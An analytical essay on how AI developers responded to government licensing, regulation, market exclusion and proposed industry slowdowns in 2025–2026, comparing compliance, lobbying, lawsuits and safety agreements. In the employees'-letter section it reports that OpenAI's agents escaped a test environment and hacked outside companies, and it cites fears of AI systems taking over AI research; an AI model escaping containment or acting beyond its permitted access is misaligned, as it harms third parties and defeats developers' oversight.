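President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency normally must publish a draft and answer comments on it.

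A case involving Anthropic soon showed how broad that discretion was. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), the White House raised a security vulnerability and Anthropic disputed its severity. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Export controls normally restrict sales abroad, but Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the models were offline worldwide for 18 days. They returned on 1 July.

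When the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the company complied and made the model more widely available later. Its cooperation doesn't show that it was content with the arrangement, because a developer that knows what happened to Anthropic has good reason to grant such a request.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. It differs from an ordinary licence mainly in its secrecy. Because the administration hasn't published the framework, outsiders can't tell which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether participating developers can still share their models with other governments. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House doesn't plan to release the text, which states that it doesn't restrict open models once they are released. In November *The Information*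 reported that the administration was still refusing to share information about the framework.

Secrecy probably hurts newcomers most. A developer that has already negotiated with officials knows roughly what they want, but a newcomer might finish training a model before learning that the framework covers it.

But the first company to lose its products was Anthropic, one of the leaders. This counts against the simplest version of the regulatory capture charge, at least as applied to Anthropic, because a company that controlled its regulator wouldn't have had its best models taken off the market. It also shows that an incumbent can have a serious grievance. Anthropic objected to how officials had used their power, but it kept asking for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. In terms of power transition theory, it wanted a different order with more regulation, and it pursued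 this by publishing proposals and promising money to support them.

### The threat to open-weight models

Licensing affects open-weight developers most. They can't recall a released model if it later fails a test, and they often earn too little from each model to pay for many tests. In 2026 the strongest of them were Chinese, which gave American officials another reason to restrict them.

Axios reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off unlicensed American access to their models. The White House also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Other officials, who feared regulation would stifle innovation, stopped both plans. In June 2026 a multi-agency panel approved blacklisting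 DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the idea in July. According to *New York Times* reporting summarised by The Decoder, the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary debated options including sanctions, a blacklist of Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them.

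On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter against such restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the public campaign, while Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with steering the letter. In the text, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argue that open weights increase competition, free customers from relying on one supplier, and let defenders study the same capabilities that attackers use. They concede that nobody can control a model after its release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They also ask the government to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, so the letter addresses new entrants' complaints about chips as well as the threat of a ban.

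Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The list eventually grew to more than 270 companies and organisations, including Amazon, Mistral and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic never signed, and neither did DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, which had the most to lose but whose support would have done little to help in Washington.

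The late signatures are weak evidence of what OpenAI and Google wanted. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) thinks they joined because attention had shifted to their absence. If the *Times* is right, OpenAI signed a letter defending open models within weeks of lobbying against Chinese ones. The letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing weights, so signing it required almost no sacrifice from OpenAI.

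Anthropic agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control, but Amodei doubted its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted tests to settle such questions before each release.

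Masnick replies that Anthropic's opposition to a ban is nominal, because its other proposals would stop developers from making good open models. He regards distillation as a form of learning, and finds Anthropic's complaint about it hypocritical because the company paid a large settlement over its library of pirated books. His argument about a ban has some force for Chinese developers, which would lose both chips and distilled data. It has less force for an American developer that can buy chips and trains on its own data, because that developer would face only the tests.

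The administration shelved the proposals and turned to making American models more competitive. The industry's campaign was probably one reason, but the government had already held back in June to protect relations with Beijing, and in July it was expecting Xi Jinping to visit in September. The campaign didn't stop narrower measures. On the day the letter appeared, the Department of Homeland Security issued an order against DeepSeek that became public only in October.

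### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's approach is more open than the American one, and developers have complained about it more publicly. Its AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they are meeting those duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last applying only to the most capable models. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they have to show this in their own way and can expect more questions from regulators.

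Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had already said in 2024 that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from Europe because regulation there was unpredictable. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, denied companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use the multimodal models themselves. This restriction kept a free model from European developers, but Meta did not break any promise by imposing it.

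xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the chapter on safety and security and rejected the other two. It said that parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. This is the reverse of what one would expect if restrictive rules drove developers to economise on safety first. The safety chapter may simply have been the cheapest for xAI to accept, since copyright claims could affect all the data it trains on.

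Most other leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, signed the whole code. Google signed while warning that the rules could slow Europe's progress in AI. Mistral also signed, although its chief executive had joined other European business leaders that same month in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years. A small developer may gain more than a large one from an official compliance template, because it has fewer lawyers to design its own.

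Meta and xAI then pursued their objections in American politics and courts. In September 2025, Meta set up a political fund with tens of millions of dollars to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. In December, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. xAI had rejected similar demands in Europe.

In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. xAI restricted the feature. There is little reason to think the company had loosely restricted its image tools because of its grievance against the code. It had already released a generator with a "spicy" mode in August 2025, and it marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals in every market.

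Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is therefore 15 percent. The Commission can set a lower fine, but a small developer that hasn't signed the code risks a larger share of its turnover than Meta does if the Commission disagrees with its reading of the Act.

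### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
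|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei until 27 February to accept such a term |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Claude a supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

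Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), one of her reasons was that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its own software. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with the company.

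On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found no retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but protect Anthropic's other business with contractors and civilian agencies.

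Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, it argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

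Anthropic lost a market in this dispute because it kept its safety limits. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It could have ended the dispute at once by giving up the limits, but it sued instead. Anthropic could afford to, since investors valued it at $965 billion in May, two months after the designation. A company that depended on the Pentagon for most of its revenue might well have accepted the new terms.

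Rivals could also take the lost business. At the end of February OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which allowed use for all lawful purposes, though OpenAI said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A large customer can weaken safety limits across an industry by giving its business to rivals, even if the developer it punishes never gives in.

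### Chinese models in Western markets

The order against DeepSeek requires federal civilian agencies to remove its products and stop buying them. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. A software firm that uses a DeepSeek model for one feature may therefore have to replace that model to keep its government customers. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) cites experts who said the effect could spread to cloud providers and private businesses.

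The US government gave security reasons for the ban, including DeepSeek's use of servers in China and the risk that Beijing could obtain sensitive data. The public protest came from the Chinese government. The headline of Chan's *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (2026) attributes a complaint about "overstretching" the concept of national security to DeepSeek, but Zhang's *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026) attributes that language to China's foreign and commerce ministries. The commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause substantive harm. As with chips, the dispute quickly became one between governments, and DeepSeek's own view is hard to establish.

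DeepSeek's conduct elsewhere gives a better idea of how it responds to losing a market. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked its app after the company said that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads the following month. DeepSeek cooperated there, revised its privacy policy, and returned to the app stores in April. It later made binding commitments to Italy's competition authority to warn users more clearly that its models can generate false information. Regulators got more from DeepSeek when they offered it a way back into the market, and the American order doesn't seem to offer one.

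### The responses compared

| Developer | Grievance | Response | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Forced withdrawal of two models | Complied, after disputing the reason | No known reduction |
| OpenAI | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Complied | Slower release |
| Signatories of the open-weights letter | Proposed restrictions on open models | Sought to change the rules | No known reduction |
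| Meta | EU code of practice | Stayed out, and lobbied in the United States | Avoided new safety commitments |
| xAI | EU code of practice | Joined one chapter, stayed out of two, and sued California | Accepted the safety chapter |
| Mistral | EU AI Act | Complied, and sought to change the rules | Accepted the safety chapter |
| Anthropic | Exclusion from military work | Sued | Kept its limits on use |
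| DeepSeek | Blocked or suspended apps | Rejected Italy's authority, but complied in South Korea | More warnings to users |

Developers lobbied or sued in five of these eight cases and complied in four (Mistral did both). Meta stayed out of an agreement entirely, and xAI stayed out of part of one. None of the eight broke a safety agreement in response to its grievance, and none is known to have cut safety work to gain speed. Meta's refusal comes closest to a loss of safety, since it left one of the richest developers outside the code's safety chapter. In February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause development, but the dispute was about its terms of use, which Hegseth wanted changed and Anthropic refused to change.

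The count probably makes the developers look better than they are. Lawsuits and open letters are public, whereas a company that cut a week from its testing schedule would have good reason to hide it. Half of these grievances are also less than a year old. The eight cases are the prominent ones, and some companies appear more than once, so the proportions are weak evidence about AI developers in general.

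Even so, the lawful responses often worked. The campaign for open weights helped defeat a broad ban within weeks, Lin's ruling restored much of Anthropic's government business, and DeepSeek got back into South Korea. A developer that can recover its losses lawfully has less to gain from breaking an agreement. If the appeals court rejects Anthropic's petition, the company will have fewer lawful ways to recover its military business and will be more tempted to give up its limits on how the Pentagon may use Claude.

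## Which developers joined, refused or loosened safety agreements

Developers with complaints about licensing, regulation or lost markets mostly complied, lobbied or sued. Safety agreements are a more direct test of whether dissatisfied developers give up on safety, because a company can usually refuse to join one or weaken its own promises without breaking the law. Since 2024, the leading developers have signed two broad agreements and argued in public about whether to slow down together. Some have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if rivals don't match them.

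### The Seoul commitments

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below its own limits.

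Twenty companies signed the commitments, and METR's December 2025 list of companies with a published framework had twelve names. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and the final version in August, three months after its own deadline. The commitments carried no penalties for companies that did not publish a framework.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following one. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public several weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British members of parliament later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments called for transparency but set no deadline for reporting test results, so the two sides had no agreed standard for settling the dispute.

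### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision in a footnote.

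The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards protect fewer people if dangerous users can switch to another company's model. The clause also limits how much a careful developer can lose. Suppose a developer with strict safeguards loses 3 units of sales a month for as long as a rival has none. Without the clause, it loses 36 in a year. If the clause lets it drop most of the safeguards after two months, it loses little more than 6. That smaller potential loss might be acceptable to companies that would otherwise promise nothing, so the clause could bring them in.

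The clause is a poor deterrent, though it resembles the retaliation that holds a cartel together. When OpenAI lowers its safeguards, the harm falls mostly on the public and not on a rival that doesn't care about safety. The clause can also apply when nobody has broken a promise. If a developer that never signed anything releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may loosen its requirements to just above that developer's level. A third company that has promised to match OpenAI may then loosen its own, so the least careful developer would set the standard for all three.

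OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. A developer that wanted to cut its safety work for other reasons, such as a grievance against a regulator, could probably use some competitor's conduct as an excuse. The promise to announce any adjustment is therefore OpenAI's most useful condition, because outsiders could at least examine the excuse.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

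Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it removed this unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors kept racing ahead. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said it would still consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, and it promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

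Kaplan's argument is stronger for a developer in the middle of the field than for a leader. Stopping a middling developer's work barely delays the most capable models, but when the leader stops, they arrive later and rivals have no better model to distil from. The condition Anthropic kept reflects this difference, but Anthropic itself judges whether it is leading and how large the risk is.

Critics considered the change a broken promise. A commitment to pause matters only when rivals are moving fast, and Anthropic dropped it because they were. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build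 it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed, along with some people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic announced the change, so it was more like Japan's notice of withdrawal from the Washington treaty than Japan's undeclared cruiser tonnage. But Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model whose risks it can't keep within limits. Each company sets its own limits, so outsiders would find it hard to show that the new policy breaks the commitments.

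The February change is weak evidence of how developers act on grievances. Anthropic removed the promise in the same week that Hegseth gave it an ultimatum over military work, but a company is unlikely to rewrite its main safety policy in a few days, and Anthropic said it made the change because of how fast its rivals were moving. It was dissatisfied with the lack of rules for all developers, rather than with a rule that had cost it money.

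### The employees' letter

The joint effort to slow AI development began in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

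On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By Willison's count, 1,324 of them eventually signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that the signatories worried about AI systems taking over AI research, because progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

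The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a supporting statement from OpenAI, which expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

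A developer gives up very little by asking for tools, and the request doesn't show what the developer would do once the tools existed and a slowdown began to delay its own products. The letter is better evidence about the employees, who signed a statement of concern that could hurt their employers' business.

### Four leaders agree and two refuse

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wrote that day that they agreed.

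The essay proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators employee-like access, with office space, badges and company laptops. Next, developers and democratic governments would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the United States would seek agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "great idea", said OpenAI would do the same, and thought developers needn't wait for a new law or an exemption from antitrust rules.

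The third step would ask Chinese developers to accept limits while the United States kept denying them chips. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, which may be true for a leader. A Chinese developer, however, would be agreeing to stay behind and would still have its grievance over compute. In Powell's terms, the designers would be asking the developer for restraint without raising its share of the benefits.

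Two other executives rejected a slowdown on 15 September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that customers don't want AI agents that disobey them, so developers already have a strong reason to make their models safe. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that a company should stop if it finds a product is unsafe, but that developers should otherwise "run as fast as they can". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes both in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

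Zuckerberg's argument works best for harms that customers notice. Someone whose AI agent buys the wrong flight will complain or switch to another product. But a criminal who uses a model to write malicious software has no reason to complain, and the victims may never have bought anything from the developer. The chemical industry's safety code had a similar weakness with pollution.

### The antitrust suit

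By 21 September, someone had sued over the proposed slowdown. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the suit alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) and Google coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm their paying subscribers. The leaders of all four companies had endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had rejected the slowdown, are not defendants.

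American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily made an agreement, so the plaintiffs will probably need evidence of private coordination or of conduct that makes sense only if the companies had a deal. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that Altman had said OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google. His statement gives the plaintiffs some support, although companies can lawfully collaborate on many kinds of safety work.

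Even a weak suit makes joining a pacing agreement less attractive if members face legal costs and developers that refuse to join don't. It also favours unilateral promises, because a developer that delays its own model without asking rivals to do the same has no agreement to defend in court. But a developer that slows down alone has the least protection against being overtaken.

### The White House accord

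On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up.

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including its potential for hacking and for biological and chemical harm.
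- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord allows for these measures to become law later but creates no legal duties, penalties or deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei described it as only a start, while David Sacks, the White House adviser, presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

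The accord adopts only part of Amodei's plan. It calls for outside evaluators but not for giving them an employee's access. A firm could probably satisfy the accord by visiting twice a year and reading the documents it was given. An evaluator with a badge and a laptop might notice that staff had skipped a test. The accord doesn't mention the pace of development. It also lacks the Seoul commitments' promise not to build a model whose risks are too high, although the three remaining layers of oversight might help a company keep that promise.

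Microsoft and Amazon sent Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos to the lunch where the companies agreed on the text, but neither company signed it. Both had signed the Seoul commitments and the European code of practice, which had more specific terms, so a missing signature does not show that a company opposes safety rules.

### Meta as drafter

The idea for the accord reportedly came from Zuckerberg, two weeks after he had rejected a slowdown. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor, which had three sources, and Politico, which had five. The idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang, who helped to gather support, and sent round a draft before the lunch. Meta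 declined to comment to Politico.

Meta stayed out of the European code in 2025 but wrote an American agreement. In the scheme of five responses, this counts as seeking to change the rules. An agreement without deadlines or limits on pace would require little of Meta, and it would let the company describe itself as committed to safety when Congress next considered a bill. Meta, which had objected to a slowdown, reportedly had more influence on the text than the developer that had proposed it.

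Meta also reportedly lobbied against a proposed body to oversee frontier developers, which would fit its pattern of opposing outside supervision while supporting supervision it arranges itself. Musk reportedly lobbied against the body too, but those reports are unconfirmed and would be hard to reconcile with his support for a slower pace. Several independent sources describe the drafting of the accord, so the case for seeing Meta as a company rewriting the rules doesn't depend on either claim.

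Meta's actions can also be understood as a defence of the existing order. In September 2026 American law set no limit on how fast a developer could improve its models. Amodei wanted to change that, so by Organski's standards Anthropic was the challenger. A loose voluntary accord would be a sensible defence because it responded to public alarm after the summer's hacking incidents without changing who makes the decisions. This interpretation explains the timing better than a grievance does, since Meta hadn't lost anything under American rules that autumn, though it may well have feared that it soon would.

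Zuckerberg may also have meant what he said. He wrote that Meta had delayed the release of Muse, its AI agent, over safety and security concerns, and that it hadn't asked other companies to go first. An accord in which each company inspects its own products, with some outside help, follows naturally from that approach. The delay is hard to assess because the account comes from Zuckerberg, who was using it to argue against regulation. Companies also delay products for commercial reasons and then cite safety.

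Trump's preferences may have influenced the text more than Meta's did. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape it. Trump had dismissed recent warnings about AI as exaggerated, and he was unlikely to sign a draft with penalties or limits on the speed of development. If his preferences did matter more, Zuckerberg correctly guessed what the White House would accept, and another author would have written something similar.

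Meta's later conduct could help show which of these explanations is right. Meta would probably appoint the outside auditor and the board committee soon if it sincerely favours self-regulation, although the accord sets no date. If it fights a bill that only writes the four layers into law, the accord was probably meant to prevent legislation.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help.

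The limit proposed by Anthropic CEO Amodei would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to do research on the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The waiting period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

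Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one. A developer that waits 14 days to use it does 14 days' worth of work at the old speed, when it could have done 21. Making up the other 7 takes a little under five days at the new speed. At this speedup, any wait sets the developer back by a third of its length.

| Proposal | Wait | Setback per model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own experiment | 14 days | About 5 days |
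| Amodei's proposed law, shorter version | 60 days | 20 days |
| Amodei's proposed law, longer version | 90 days | 30 days |
| AI Futures Project | About 9 months | About 90 days |

The nine-month figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published shortly after the employees' letter. The figure is probably too low, because a developer might train two or three more models during such a long wait and be unable to use any of them. The setbacks from waiting also grow as models improve. If a new model tripled the speed of research, a 14-day wait to use it would set its developer back more than nine days.

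In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called Anthropic's offer too small to take seriously. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days in total. He had earlier compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop the car rather than slow down.

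Amodei rejects stopping AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it could allow an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first. He expects Anthropic's example to put pressure on rivals because, in his account, some job candidates choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and the companies they turned down then become more interested in those practices. This "race to the top" may work for publishing safety research, which attracts staff and requires little sacrifice. It is less likely to work for a delay, since a rival that doesn't delay too gains an advantage.

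The six-week postponement is by far the larger concession if Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. A shortage of chips or an unfinished design could have delayed the start anyway, and only people inside the company can tell whether that was the case. Embedded evaluators could check, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some.

### Who would object to which limit

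Developers wouldn't all dislike the same pacing rule. The AI Futures Project describes several, and each would burden a different company.

One option would require developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, and to publish the results and code of that research. Auditors could check the first share fairly easily. Because of the publication rule, nobody would need to decide what counts as safety research, since a company that used the 25 percent to improve its models would be sharing the benefits with its competitors. Zuckerberg says that Meta already commits a significant majority of its compute to serving people, so the first requirement might barely affect Meta. It would ruin an entrant with few customers, which would have to leave most of its chips idle or sell their use cheaply.

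Anthropic applies its 14-day waiting period only to models that advance the frontier. If a law did the same, the leading developers would have to wait, while a developer that was behind could use its newest model for research on the day training finished, and so catch up. Meta might therefore benefit from one of the limits Amodei has since proposed. But Meta couldn't have known that in mid-September, because Amodei hadn't yet said what form a limit would take. A rule that slowed every company by the same proportion would have kept Meta behind.

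In the long term, the group prefers a cap on the level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company. This would reward a developer for using safer methods as well as for going slowly. But the estimates depend on judgment, and the group warns that a hostile government could misuse such a system more easily than a limit on compute, which treats every company alike. After its disputes with the government, Anthropic has good reason to prefer rules that leave officials little discretion.

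### Conduct since September

Statements about slowing down are plentiful, and evidence of anyone doing so is scarce.

| Developer | Position | Earlier grievance | View of a slowdown | Known conduct since 12 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leader | Forced withdrawal of two models, exclusion from military work | Proposed it | Signed the accord, admitted evaluators, adopted a 14-day wait, postponed training |
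| OpenAI | Leader | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Supported it | Signed the accord, put off its stock market listing, launched more autonomous products |
| Google | Leader | No specific loss | Supported it | Signed the accord |
| xAI | Behind | EU code of practice, California's data law | Supported it | Signed the accord, expanded its data centres |
| Meta | Behind | EU code of practice | Rejected it | Reportedly drafted the accord, and signed it |
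| Nvidia | Mainly a chip supplier | Lost chip sales in China | Rejected it | Gathered support for the accord, and signed it |

Anthropic has done the most, but it had also been speeding up. In November METR estimated that AI capabilities at the company were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's appeals. However, most of the period METR measured came before the September essay, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic went back on it. The next estimate will be more informative, since it should cover the 14-day wait and the postponed training run.

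OpenAI's record is mixed. Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which removes one source of pressure to release products quickly. But on the day of the accord, OpenAI launched products meant to let AI act more independently, including a personal assistant. The *New York Times* reported the same day that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators is easy to verify, and setting a start date would be more useful than further statements of support.

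Musk's support for a slower pace has had no visible effect on xAI's spending. Three days after he endorsed Amodei's essay, *Fortune* reported that he was overseeing xAI's biggest expansion yet. A new data centre can serve customers as well as train models, so the expansion doesn't contradict anything Musk said. Google has done little in public beyond signing, and Hassabis's agreement with Amodei didn't commit the company to anything specific.

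None of the six can be said to have defected, partly because the accord requires so little. A company that hasn't yet appointed an auditor is not in breach, because the accord set no deadline.

### Grievance, position and business model

Of the six signatories, two rejected a slowdown and four supported it. Comparing them is a crude test of what makes a company refuse. If grievances drive refusal, the two that refused should have had grievances and most of the four supporters should not. The same test can be applied to two other possible causes: having models that are behind the leaders', and earning most of one's money from something other than selling access to one's own models. Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising, Nvidia from chips, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, from rockets and satellite internet. Nvidia counts as behind because it makes its own models, but they aren't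 among the leading ones.

| Trait | Companies that rejected a slowdown | Companies that supported it | Probability of this match by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier grievance | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Behind the leaders | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 20% |
| Main income from elsewhere | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 40% |

The last column is the probability that both refusing companies would have the trait if refusals were distributed at random. Six companies form 15 possible pairs. The three companies behind the leaders form three of those pairs, so the probability for that trait is 3 in 15, or 20 percent.

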